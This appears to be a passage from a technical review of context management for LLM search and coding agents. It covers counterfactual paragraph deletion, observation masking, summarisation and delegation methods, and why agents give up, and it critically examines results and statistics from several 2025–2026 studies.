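Replaying a recorded run controls for question difficulty, because the question stays the same and the experimenter changes only one thing. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, replayed runs on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and could search up to four times, reading up to ten paragraphs after each search. For each paragraph the agent had read, they kept the run unchanged up to that step, deleted the paragraph and let the agent continue. This gave 23,322 comparisons between an original run and a replay.

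They measure three effects of a deletion:

$$\Delta_a = F_{\text{orig}} - F_{\text{del}}, \qquad \Delta_q = N_{\text{orig}} - N_{\text{del}}, \qquad \Delta_e = T_{\text{del}} - T_{\text{orig}}$$

$F$ is the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, $N$ is how highly the next query ranks the gold paragraphs, and $T$ is the number of turns. A positive value always means that the paragraph had helped. Each effect is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using its observed range, and the three are added:

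$$\text{CTU} = \frac{\Delta_a + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_q + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_e + 2}{5}$$

The name stands for counterfactual trajectory utility. If deleting a paragraph changes nothing, its score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a paragraph counts as helpful if it scores above 1.4.

For one question, the agent has to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who passed bills to help with global warming. Its first search returns a paragraph that identifies Linda Lingle as the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010. The paragraph doesn't mention her party, so a model that reads only this paragraph can't answer. But the agent puts Lingle's name into its next query and finds a paragraph that gives her party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a paragraph like the first bridge evidence, because without it the agent would not know whose party to look up.

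The example is less clear than it seems, because elsewhere the paper describes the agent reading, at the same step, that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If so, another paragraph had already given her name and party, and deleting the first paragraph should have changed little.

To find out how common bridge evidence is, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared CTU with an ordinary measure of usefulness: whether the model answered the question better with a given paragraph alone than with no paragraph. The correlation between the two measures was −0.026, near zero. For 35.7% of the paragraphs, CTU was above 1.4 even though the paragraph alone did not improve the model's answer.

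As the paper notes, the 35.7% share of bridge evidence adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of paragraphs improved the answer on their own, since most questions need two facts and a paragraph usually has at most one. CTU was above 1.4 for 36.85% of paragraphs, so if the two measures were unrelated, the expected share of bridge evidence would be 0.967 × 36.85%, or 35.6%. The paper also repeats the comparison using search-engine scores instead of the usefulness measure, which varies too little to correlate strongly with anything. The correlation was again close to zero (−0.016), though this check leaves out the 59% of comparisons in which two search scores disagreed.

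A bigger problem is that the threshold counts any net change, however small. If the agent gives the same answer after one extra turn, the deleted paragraph scores 1.6 and counts as helpful. Deleting any paragraph, even a useless one, can also change what the agent does next, and the result may be better or worse by chance.

The averages suggest that this happened often. Answers improved by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 after a deletion, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The average CTU was 1.39, just below the point of no effect. If a third of the paragraphs were essential, deletions should do clear harm on average, unless many other paragraphs were harmful. Random changes of path would produce the same near-zero average effect and a near-zero correlation with usefulness. Deleting paragraphs known to be irrelevant would show how many score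 above 1.4 by chance, but the paper has no such control.

The share of bridge evidence also appeared to grow with run length, from 22.3% at two turns to 41.6% at four. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues withdrew this result because they had grouped runs by the number of turns after the deletion. That number is part of CTU, so a longer replay automatically raises the score.

The evidence on how bridge paragraphs work is also mixed. Names that were typical of the relevant paragraphs appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant paragraphs. This fits the Hawaii example. But the method doesn't exclude names already in the question, such as Hawaii, which an agent is likely to repeat anyway. Names in bridge paragraphs also appeared in the next query less often than names in paragraphs that neither measure rated as useful (3.2% against 4.5%).

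Deleting one paragraph at a time can also miss evidence that matters. If two paragraphs both name Lingle, deleting only one may not change the agent's answer, so neither appears important. The same problem may have affected a small test in *DataTrace* (2026) of agents that trace faults in data systems. The software hid key evidence as soon as an agent uncovered it, but the agent changed its final diagnosis in only 2 of 17 runs that had been correct and well supported, perhaps because other evidence led to the same diagnosis. This test, too, had no repeated runs with nothing hidden, so even those two changes could be due to chance.

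A replay can also test the effect of an agent's whole history. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by Kimi K2.6 and resumed each one from the step that their software had identified as the decisive mistake. The agent recovered in 5.6% of runs when given only a general hint to reconsider and in 17.4% when given a specific correction, compared with 9.4% when it started again from the question alone. Starting again recovered only eight more runs than the general hint did, and for a second agent the difference was one run out of 300, so this is only weak evidence that the old history held the agent back.

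## Hiding old search results

Restarting a failed run throws away the agent's useful notes along with its stale search results. Observation masking replaces only the old observations with a short placeholder as the run goes on, and keeps the agent's reasoning and tool calls. This greatly shortens the context without any extra model calls. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang and colleagues ran the same questions with and without masking to find out when it improves the answers.

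### The masking rule

Their rule keeps the observations from the last five steps and every error message. At step $t$, an earlier observation $o_i$ appears in the context as

$$m(o_i) = \begin{cases} o_i & \text{if } o_i \text{ contains an error or } i \ge t - 5 \\ \text{placeholder} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The placeholder names the tool and repeats the input that the agent gave it. In one run, Tongyi DeepResearch had to identify a 19-minute film from 2017 about a boy who wants to win a special ball. The table shows part of its context before and after the software hid the first search results:

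| Part of the context | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First query | A search for the film by year, length and plot | Unchanged |
| First results | A list of pages, starting with a festival's entry for *Brazuca* (Greece, 2017, 19 minutes) | "Auto-archived at round 6", the tool's name and the query |
| Next reasoning step | The results all point to *Brazuca*, so check its director | Unchanged |

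The agent could no longer see the festival's entry, but it could still see its own note about the film. It spent the rest of the run checking the other clues and answered correctly.

Masking hides a page without deleting it. The software stores every retrieved page outside the context under a fixed number, and the agent can reopen a page by its number or web address, or search it for a phrase. An agent that realises it needs a hidden page can therefore get it back with an extra call.

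Keeping the error messages seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues hid those as well, the share of failed attempts to open a page rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 20.4% to 24.6% for one with 9 billion. Deleting failed turns improved results in the household game that Wang and colleagues used, but the deletion removed both the failed action and its error message. Hiding only the message leaves the faulty call in the context with no sign that it failed.

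### Results for 17 combinations

Zhang and colleagues tested nine open models, with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. They used three retrievers: BM25, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and AgentIR-4B, an embedding retriever that reads the agent's reasoning along with its query. They ran 17 of the 27 possible combinations. Each cell gives the accuracy without masking, in percent, and then the change with masking, in points:

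| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | AgentIR-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.6 (+6.3) | 41.9 (+5.8) | 48.1 (+10.8) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9 (+6.6) | 46.1 (+9.6) | 54.9 (+8.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.7 (+6.2) | 48.0 (+5.7) | 63.3 (+10.0) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 45.5 (+2.7) | 55.9 (+10.4) | 72.5 (+3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | – | – | 62.9 (+11.7) |
| OpenResearcher-30B | – | – | 68.6 (+2.6) |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | – | 79.4 (+0.1) |
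| DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | – | 80.5 (+3.8) |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | – | – | 80.7 (−1.1) |

Masking raised accuracy in 16 of the 17 combinations, and the average change was 6.1 points. Zhang and colleagues see an inverted U in the gains. With a weak retriever, the gain stays near 6 points because the context contains little evidence for masking to uncover. The gain peaks at 11.7 points when a strong retriever finds the evidence but a middling model can't pick it out from the noise. A strong model can ignore the noise without masking, so it gains little, and masking may remove something it would have used.

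Several results don't fit this explanation well. Qwen3.6-35B gained only 2.7 points with BM25, less than half as much as the other three models gained with the same weak retriever. Four combinations of model and retriever had similar accuracy without masking, between 45.5% and 48.1%, but their gains ranged from 2.7 to 10.8 points. Among the combinations with the highest unmasked accuracy, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Tongyi DeepResearch scored within 0.2 points of each other, but masking raised DeepSeek's score by 3.8 points and lowered Tongyi's by 1.1. Tongyi's loss is about nine questions out of 830, which could easily be chance.

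Strong models also have fewer errors left to fix. Masking reduced the number of errors by nearly a third for Qwen3.5-35B, by about a fifth for DeepSeek V4 Flash and by only 8% for Qwen3.5-4B with BM25. By this measure, DeepSeek's gain is much closer to the peak than to a collapse. The strongest models were tested only with the best retriever, so the table can't show whether gpt-oss-120b would gain more from masking when its search results are worse. *CORE* cites the study for the more modest conclusion that the effect of masking depends on the agent and the retriever, which the data support.

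Zhang and colleagues also ran four of the models on three sets of questions with live web search. Masking helped in nine of these 12 tests and made no difference in two. In the remaining test, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on GAIA fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The same model gained 8.0 points on xBench-DeepSearch, and they attribute the reversal to its lower unmasked score there, 70.0%. But a 2.8-point difference in starting scores does little to explain a 12.8-point swing. GAIA has only 103 questions and xBench-DeepSearch only 100, so the loss amounts to five questions and the gain to eight.

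### Repaired and broken questions

As with document order, many answers can change even when accuracy changes little. For Qwen3.5-35B with AgentIR, masking corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. Its net gain was 11.7 points, or 97 questions, so a ratio of exactly three to one would mean about 146 answers corrected and 49 made wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was about one to one, so its accuracy hardly changed.

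Zhang and colleagues conclude that masking helps and harms the stronger model equally. That is possible, but the models' outputs are partly random, so in a second run without masking, some wrong answers would also become right and some right answers wrong, in roughly equal numbers. The one-to-one ratio therefore doesn't prove that masking affected the answers. The three-to-one ratio is much harder to explain by chance.

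Masking also made agents search more, adding between 20 and 92 tool calls per question on BrowseComp-Plus, depending on the combination. Some of these calls replaced hidden material, and others explored new leads in the space that masking had freed. Total token use is the length of the context summed over all steps. With masking, it was lower for repaired questions but much higher for broken ones, because the agent had to search again and reopen pages.

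One question that the agent answered correctly only with masking asks for a guitarist who formed a band at high school in the 1970s and died in 2003. Without masking, the agent settled on a Moroccan band and gave a wrong name after 24 rounds. With masking, it tried one wrong band after another until it found Sankomota, from Lesotho, in round 32, and then correctly named Frank Leepa. The extra rounds evidently helped, but the example doesn't show whether the agent also read its results better because fewer were visible.

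Masking may do more than allow extra searches, because the combinations of model and retriever with the most extra calls did not tend to gain the most. Gpt-oss-20b made 92 extra calls with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and gained 5.7 points, while Qwen3.5-9B made 20 with AgentIR and gained 8.1. This is only weak evidence, since both the models and the retrievers differ. A proper test would fix the number of searches and compare accuracy with and without masking.

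It is hard to identify exactly how masking does harm. For example, gpt-oss-120b was asked when a Kenyan musician's relationship ended, and it answered correctly only without masking. The musician had said in an interview that the relationship ended in June 2023 and that he announced the break-up in August. Without masking, the model opened the interview and answered June. With masking, it saw both dates in a search snippet but never opened the interview. It later read an article about the announcement and answered August.

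The paper attributes the error to masking because the snippet was no longer visible by the end of the run. But at its third step the agent had written both dates in its reasoning, which masking is not supposed to hide, so the right answer should still have been in the context. Losing the source may have made the agent's note less convincing, or the agent may have overlooked the note.

### The signal-to-noise measure

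Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions masking would repair. They first measured how much of what an agent had read was useful. Let $G$ be the set of gold documents for a question and $U_t$ the set of different pages the agent has seen by step $t$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$y_t = \frac{|U_t \cap G|}{|U_t \setminus G| + 1}$$

The numerator is the number of gold pages the agent has seen. The denominator is the number of other pages it has seen, plus one so that it can't be zero. An agent that has seen 20 pages, two of them gold, has a ratio of $2/(18 + 1) \approx 0.105$. If it reads 20 more pages and none is gold, the ratio falls to $2/39 \approx 0.051$, although the agent has lost no evidence.

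In real use, nobody knows the gold pages in advance, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the ratio from simple features of the unmasked run, such as the number of steps and pages so far. They combined this estimate with a measure of the run's length and complexity, and trained a classifier to separate the questions that masking repaired from the rest. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random repaired case above a random unrepaired one (0.5 for guessing).

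The AUC was 0.80 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.74 for gpt-oss-120b, both with AgentIR, but only 0.54 for Qwen3.5-4B with BM25. Zhang and colleagues infer that masking helps strong models in long runs with little signal, and that these runs can be recognised.

A simpler explanation is that masking can correct an answer only where the agent first got the question wrong. The comparison group includes the questions it answered correctly, which make up about 80% of the total for the two strong models. The runs on those questions are probably shorter and contain more signal. A classifier could therefore score well by separating hard questions from easy ones, without learning anything about masking. A developer deciding when to turn masking on would need to know which failed runs it fixes and which successful runs it breaks.

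### What low attention can and can't prove

Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention models give to old search results, to explain why hiding them often does no harm. They took 150 unmasked runs from each of three Qwen models and recorded the attention weights at the first token of every reasoning step. On average, 53.7% of the attention went to the agent's past reasoning and 25.6% to past search results. The rest went to the instructions, the question and the current step. Since search results make up over 85% of the content tokens, a reasoning token received, very roughly, more than ten times as much attention as a search-result token.

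Attention to observations was also concentrated on recent ones, with about 65% going to the most recent tenth of past turns. In a 50-turn run, that tenth is the five turns that masking keeps, so the older observations would receive only about 9% of all attention. Attention to reasoning was spread more evenly and rose again for the oldest turns, where the agent had broken down the question and made its plan.

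This makes it plausible that most old results matter little, but it doesn't prove that any particular page is useless. If an agent needs one page out of 40, the average over all 40 will be low even if the agent reads that one closely. The averages also combine many attention heads, though a single head may be enough to retrieve a fact. They cover only a quarter of the layers, because the others use a different mechanism that the study did not measure.

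Measuring at the first token of a reasoning step is also a problem, because the model hasn't yet written what it is looking for. It might turn back to an old page later, when it compares two candidates or writes its answer.

Even a perfect record of attention would not measure influence. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which reasoning steps affect a model's answer, cautions that attention weights do not necessarily imply a causal link. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that methods that keep only the most-attended tokens also assume that attention reflects influence. Removing pages tests influence more directly. Old results sometimes do matter by this test, because masking them probably made Qwen3.5-35B fail at least some questions it had answered correctly.

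### Which pages agents reopen

The second piece of evidence is that, without masking, agents mostly reopened either the page they had just retrieved or the first page of the run, and rarely anything in between. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents have little use for the pages in the middle.

But an agent has no reason to reopen a page that is still in its context. The masked runs are a better test, and the pattern was stronger in them. Agents reopened the first page most often in the settings that gained most from masking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that masking pushes weaker models to return to their starting point, as stronger models do. Alternatively, the agents may have still needed the first page and had to fetch it again after the software hid it.

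In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, Mason (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions and simulated 1.4 million removals of old tool output. The agent later requested the removed content in only 0.0254% of cases, or about one in 4,000. However, because the removals were only simulated, the agent had never lost the content and had little reason to request it again. In live sessions, Mason replaced hidden material with a placeholder containing instructions for rereading the file, which models followed without further prompting. Under extreme pressure, the agent kept reopening what the software had just hidden.

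Making hidden material easy to recover may not improve results. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that restored hidden output word for word. In more than half of the settings with this tool, no agent used it. Across 32 comparisons, the success rate averaged 0.36 points lower with the tool than with masking alone, a negligible difference. Agents may not need the hidden output, or they may not recognize when they need it.

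### Earlier and later work on coding agents

Masking was common in coding agents before anyone studied it closely in search agents. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared it with a more elaborate method, in which a model summarises the old part of the history. Their agents had to fix 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Masking hid all but the last ten observations, while the other method summarised 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten in full. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the average cost per problem in brackets:

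| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

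In four of the five rows, masking cut the cost by more than half, and agents using it solved about as many problems as they did with summaries, or more. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' results, the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking fell by 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Both drops were statistically significant, although the paper concludes that neither method significantly reduced the success rate. Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns per run with summaries and 44 with masking.

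The best number of observations to keep depends on the software. Keeping ten worked well in one coding framework but sharply reduced performance in another, OpenHands, until Lindenbauer and colleagues increased the number. They suspect OpenHands needs a longer window because it leaves failed attempts in the history, where they take up some of the last ten places. Search agents may be less sensitive to window size. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the model of that name, keeping only the last five observations raised the model's search score from 55.3% to 62.0%, and other window sizes gave the same result.

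The savings have turned out to depend on how providers charge. If a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, a provider can reuse stored computation for that part and charge less for it. Masking changes an old part of the prompt, so the provider has to process everything after that point again. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, work out when hiding a result still saves money. Let $B$ be the number of tokens removed, $S$ the number of tokens after them, $R$ the number of remaining requests and $c$ the price of a stored token relative to a new one. Masking pays if

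$$R\,c\,B > (1 - c)\,S$$

Suppose the software hides 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Reprocessing the 5,000 tokens once adds the price of 4,500 new tokens, and each later request saves the price of 100. The agent must therefore make more than 45 further requests before hiding the tokens saves money.

With the ten-observation rule, the software makes such a change at nearly every step. On 201 coding problems, the rule cut costs by 19% to 25% for two models when stored tokens had no discount, but raised them by 87% to 116% when stored tokens were a tenth of the normal price. Masking also changed how the agent acted, which the formula doesn't account for. One of the models fetched hidden content again about twice per run and took five more steps. The share of problems solved changed by only −0.5 and +2.0 points.

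The size of the context window seems to matter more for accuracy. Fan and colleagues tested four models on the 500 SWE-bench problems with four window sizes. Averaged over the models, masking alone raised the success rate by 35 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, 16 points with 64,000, 5 with 96,000 and 3 with 128,000. Without any context management, 79% of runs failed because they overflowed the window at the smallest size, compared with 9% at the largest. Masking therefore helped mostly by letting the agent finish, and much less by giving it a cleaner context to read.

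Some of the gains from masking in search agents may also come from freeing room in the context window. In the runs that Liu and colleagues recorded, Tongyi DeepResearch often filled its window before it could answer. In the masking study, which used different software and a better retriever, it answered 80.7% of the questions correctly with its full history, so overflow can't have ended more than about a fifth of its runs. Extra room could therefore help it only a little, and it was the only model on BrowseComp-Plus that masking didn't help.

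## Giving up early, and ways to shorten the history

A search agent can also fail with plenty of room left in its context window. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four large open models on 100 BrowseComp questions, with five runs per question. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and a limit of 100 turns. No run hit either limit, but 55% to 66% of the runs failed, depending on the model, mostly because the agent gave up or submitted a wrong answer that it doubted.

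### Four ways a run can end

Xia and colleagues sort runs by how they end:

- In a confident answer, the agent's last reasoning presents the answer as meeting every condition in the question.
- In an uncertain answer, the agent names an answer, but its last reasoning says that some condition is unmet or unverified.
- An agent that gives up says it can't solve the problem and names no clear answer.
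- A run has no answer if it reaches the context limit or the turn limit first.

A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs.

In one question, the agent had to name the 2005 governor of a state that shares its state bird with another state, has the lowest population density in its country, and has a border of over 800 km with a neighbouring state. The agent answered Frank Murkowski of Alaska, although it had noted that Alaska shares neither its bird nor a border with another American state. The right answer is Shilendra Kumar Singh, who was governor of Arunachal Pradesh in India. This mistake is the reverse of the Idaho one, and it counts as an uncertain wrong answer. In another run, the agent gave up on a question about a family of siblings because it decided the question was a riddle from Instagram and TikTok, sites it couldn't open. The answer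 was the singer Bobby Womack.

An inconclusive search failure is a run that ends in giving up or in an uncertain wrong answer. The table shows how the BrowseComp runs ended, in percent:

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
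| MiniMax M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |

More than 80% of each model's failures were inconclusive. MiniMax usually offered a doubtful answer and rarely gave up, while GLM-4.7 usually gave up, but their combined rates of doubtful answers and giving up were similar. The combined rate was lower on easier questions. For Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, it was about 25% on BrowseComp-Plus and 17% to 20% on xbench-DeepSearch.

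Xia and colleagues argue that many of these runs stopped too soon. They point out that inconclusive failures were also common among the failed runs on questions that the same model got right in at least four of its five attempts. The model can evidently solve such questions, but the other attempts may have succeeded because they began with a luckier query, so this doesn't prove that the failed run needed only more searching.

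### Failed attempts and the instruction to continue

Inconclusive failures became more common as runs grew longer. As with other recorded searches, this could be because the longer runs had harder questions. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured how badly each run was going. A language model read the agent's reasoning at every step and marked the steps that showed repeated failure or no progress. A run's struggle score is the share of its steps that were marked.

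Runs with higher struggle scores generally ended inconclusively more often than other runs of similar length, and longer runs did so more often than shorter runs with similar scores. Xia and colleagues conclude that traces of failed attempts in the context make an agent more likely to stop. But hard questions could still cause both the struggle and the failure. The measure is also partly circular, since a step counts as struggling if the agent says it still can't find the answer, which is nearly the same as giving up. Xiao and Yu's invented dead-end histories are better evidence that failed attempts can change an agent's behaviour, though the effect was large in only one of the models they tested.

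Xia and colleagues also tried telling an agent to keep searching, up to twice per run, when it gave up or submitted an uncertain wrong answer. GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8%, or by two runs out of 500. Qwen3.5's fell from 53.4% to 53.0%, and the changes on the other two sets of questions were even smaller.

An unchanged history may have kept leading the agents to the same conclusion. However, the paper doesn't report how much they searched after the instruction, so its figures don't show whether they repeated their last answer or made many more searches and found nothing.

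### Seven ways to shorten the history

Xia and colleagues then changed the history itself, comparing seven methods that summarise old material, delete it, or keep it out of the main context by delegating the work.

In the three summarising methods, the agent writes a summary of the run so far, which replaces the history, and the search continues. The methods differ only in when this happens. One summarises when the context reaches a set length (32,000 tokens on BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus), another every ten turns, and the third when at least half of the previous ten turns count as struggling.

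Three methods delete tool results but leave the agent's reasoning in place. Discard-all removes every result except the latest when the context reaches the length limit. Keep-latest works like observation masking and keeps only the results from the last three turns. A combined method does the same as keep-latest and also summarises the history at the length limit.

In FoldAgent, the delegating method, the main agent hands a task to a sub-agent, which searches in a separate context and returns only a summary of what it found. The main agent decides when to delegate, whereas fixed rules trigger the other six methods.

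The table gives the results on BrowseComp. Accuracy and unanswered questions are percentages, and tool calls are averages per question.

| Method | Qwen3.5: accuracy | Tool calls | Unanswered | GLM-4.7: accuracy | Tool calls | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Summary at set length | 46.6 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 41.6 |
| Summary every 10 turns | 46.6 | 53.7 | 38.4 | 44.0 | 65.3 | 48.8 |
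| Summary when struggling | 45.8 | 53.4 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 |
| Discard-all | 44.6 | 40.8 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Keep-latest | 43.8 | 40.5 | 4.2 | 42.0 | 50.3 | 5.8 |
| Keep-latest with summaries | 48.2 | 46.8 | 17.6 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 12.8 |
| FoldAgent | 54.0 | 57.4 | 30.4 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 42.6 |

Every method raised accuracy, by 8 to 19 percentage points, and led the agent to make 1.7 to 2.7 times as many tool calls. Summarising and delegating reduced the rate of inconclusive failures to between 0.2% and 6.4%, while discard-all and keep-latest left it at 19% to 39%. The last two methods keep the agent's own notes about its failed attempts in the context, which fits the idea that traces of failure matter.

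### Which method for which model?

FoldAgent worked best for Qwen3.5, averaging 64.9% accuracy over the three sets of questions, compared with 54.4% for the full history. For GLM-4.7 it was the worst of the seven methods, at 57.5%, while five of the others scored within a point of each other at about 60%. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' ability as agents, since the main agent must decide what to delegate and when. They recommend delegation for strong agents and keep-latest with summaries for weaker ones. In a smaller test on BrowseComp, GLM-5.0 also did best with FoldAgent (60.0%, against 54.2% for keep-latest with summaries).

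Two strong models and one weaker one are little evidence for a general rule, particularly as Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 differed by only 2.6 points with their full histories. Many differences between methods are also small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 1 to 5 points on BrowseComp. But the results do show that a method's score on one model isn't enough to choose it for another. A trained context manager in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) also worked differently across models, keeping raw results for GLM and Qwen agents but compressing the history nearly every round for DeepSeek and Kimi.

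The best method may even change during a run. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, describe a DeepSeek-V3.2 run in which the agent had spent most of its searches on the wrong rapper and had just found a clue about another. They continued the run from that point in three ways. A summary preserved the wrong guess, and a full reset, which deletes everything except the question, sent the agent back to broad searches. Keeping only the last five turns preserved the new clue, and the agent went on to find the answer.

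Whenever the context gets too long, their software tries all three methods, lets each continue for three turns, and has the model choose the most promising branch. On 200 BrowseComp questions, this raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy to 60.0%, compared with 52.5% for the best single method and 51.0% for choosing a branch at random. The advantage over the best single method was smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.5 points) and Tongyi DeepResearch (2.5 points).

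### A cleaner context or more searching?

All seven methods made the agents search more, so the extra searching, rather than a cleaner context, may have raised their accuracy. When GLM-4.7 summarised every ten turns, its rate of inconclusive failures (giving up or giving a doubtful answer) fell by 58 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 10 and its rate of unanswered questions rose by 49. Most of the runs that would have failed inconclusively therefore seem to have continued until they hit the 100-turn limit. These runs count as failures, so a higher limit might further raise the accuracy of the summarising methods.

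Xia and colleagues also varied the length at which Qwen3.5 summarised its history on BrowseComp:

| Summary at | Tool calls | Accuracy (%) | Inconclusive failures (%) | Unanswered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens | 41.7 | 45.0 | 20.2 | 16.0 |
| 48,000 tokens | 50.6 | 45.2 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 57.7 | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 |

Halving the limit almost eliminated inconclusive failures but raised accuracy by just 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs. Again, most of the change was a shift from inconclusive endings to unanswered questions. The test can't separate the two explanations, because a lower limit both shortens the context and leads to more searching. Xia and colleagues describe context management as a way of using more computation on each question.

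The number of searches is only part of the explanation, though. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3.5 scored 74.5% with 69 tool calls per question when it summarised at a set length, but 79.3% with only 30 calls when it combined keep-latest with summaries. Discard-all raised GLM-4.7's accuracy there from 65.6% to 77.2% with just five extra calls per question. Part of that gain probably came from the extra room in the context window, since 7.6% of the runs with a full history ended without an answer and none did with discard-all.

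### Several short runs instead of one long one

Another way to use more searches on a question is to run the agent several times from scratch and compare the answers. Xia and colleagues ran each agent eight times per question, keeping the full history in each run. They then chose an answer by majority vote or took it from the run with the fewest turns or the fewest tokens.

They also tried removing every run that gave up or ended in an uncertain answer, unless that left no runs, and then choosing from those that remained. This filter raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points. For Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, it raised majority-voting accuracy from 52.7% to 62.3%. It helped less on xbench-DeepSearch, where about 31% of Qwen3.5's confident answers were wrong.

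The filter also discards correct answers. On BrowseComp-Plus, about two-thirds of Qwen3.5's uncertain answers were right, compared with 6% on BrowseComp. Filtering still improved its results on BrowseComp-Plus, presumably because another of the eight runs often reached the right answer confidently.

Eight runs use far more tool calls than one, so Xia and colleagues compared the approaches with the number of calls held equal, using the filter and majority voting for both. The best context-management method beat repeated full-history runs on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, so more searching doesn't explain all of the gain there. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer runs end inconclusively, repeated full-history runs did as well or better.

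The comparison somewhat favours context management, because it uses the best of several context-management methods, picked after the results were known. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a cleaner context, because an agent with a summary can build on its earlier searches, while independent runs have to find the same clues again.

Feng and colleagues approach the question by splitting accuracy into two parts. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the agent submits an answer before it runs out of turns or context, and $\rho$ the probability that a submitted answer is correct. Then

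$$P(\text{correct}) = \eta\,\rho$$

A full reset turns one long run into a series of shorter attempts. If each attempt has probability $\eta_1$ of producing an answer and there is time for $N$ attempts, then approximately

$$\eta = 1 - (1 - \eta_1)^N$$

With $\eta_1 = 0.3$, four attempts give a 76% chance of an answer. The formula overestimates this chance because it treats the attempts as independent. If one attempt at a question fails, the next is likely to fail too.

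When Feng and colleagues reset the context at shorter lengths, submitted answers were more often right, even on questions that the agent answered at every length tested. They attribute this to less context rot. But a reset also deletes slow attempts before they can produce an answer, so only quick answers remain, and these tend to be right. Among Xia and colleagues' eight full-history runs, taking the answer from the run with the fewest turns raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 52.7%, without any change to the context.

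The next table covers only questions on which the context grew long enough to trigger every method. The agent had a limit of 400 turns. Each cell gives the number of questions it answered, then the number it got right.

| Model | Questions | Full reset | Summary | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 122 | 51, 35 right | 68, 35 right | 91, 43 right |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 40, 24 right | 72, 22 right | 53, 23 right |
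| Tongyi DeepResearch | 45 | 11, 9 right | 35, 9 right | 42, 9 right |

After a full reset, 82% of the answers Tongyi gave were right, compared with 21% when it kept the last five turns. It got nine questions right in both cases, so the reset only reduced the number of wrong answers, and it took more than twice as many turns. Someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one would still prefer the reset.

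Feng and colleagues also found that with small turn budgets, context management helped little and some methods did worse than keeping the full history. Much of the benefit therefore depends on having turns left. Two results from Xia and colleagues together provide the strongest evidence that the context matters too. Telling agents to continue with the same history changed almost nothing, and the best methods kept their lead at equal numbers of tool calls on two of the three sets.

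### Harder questions

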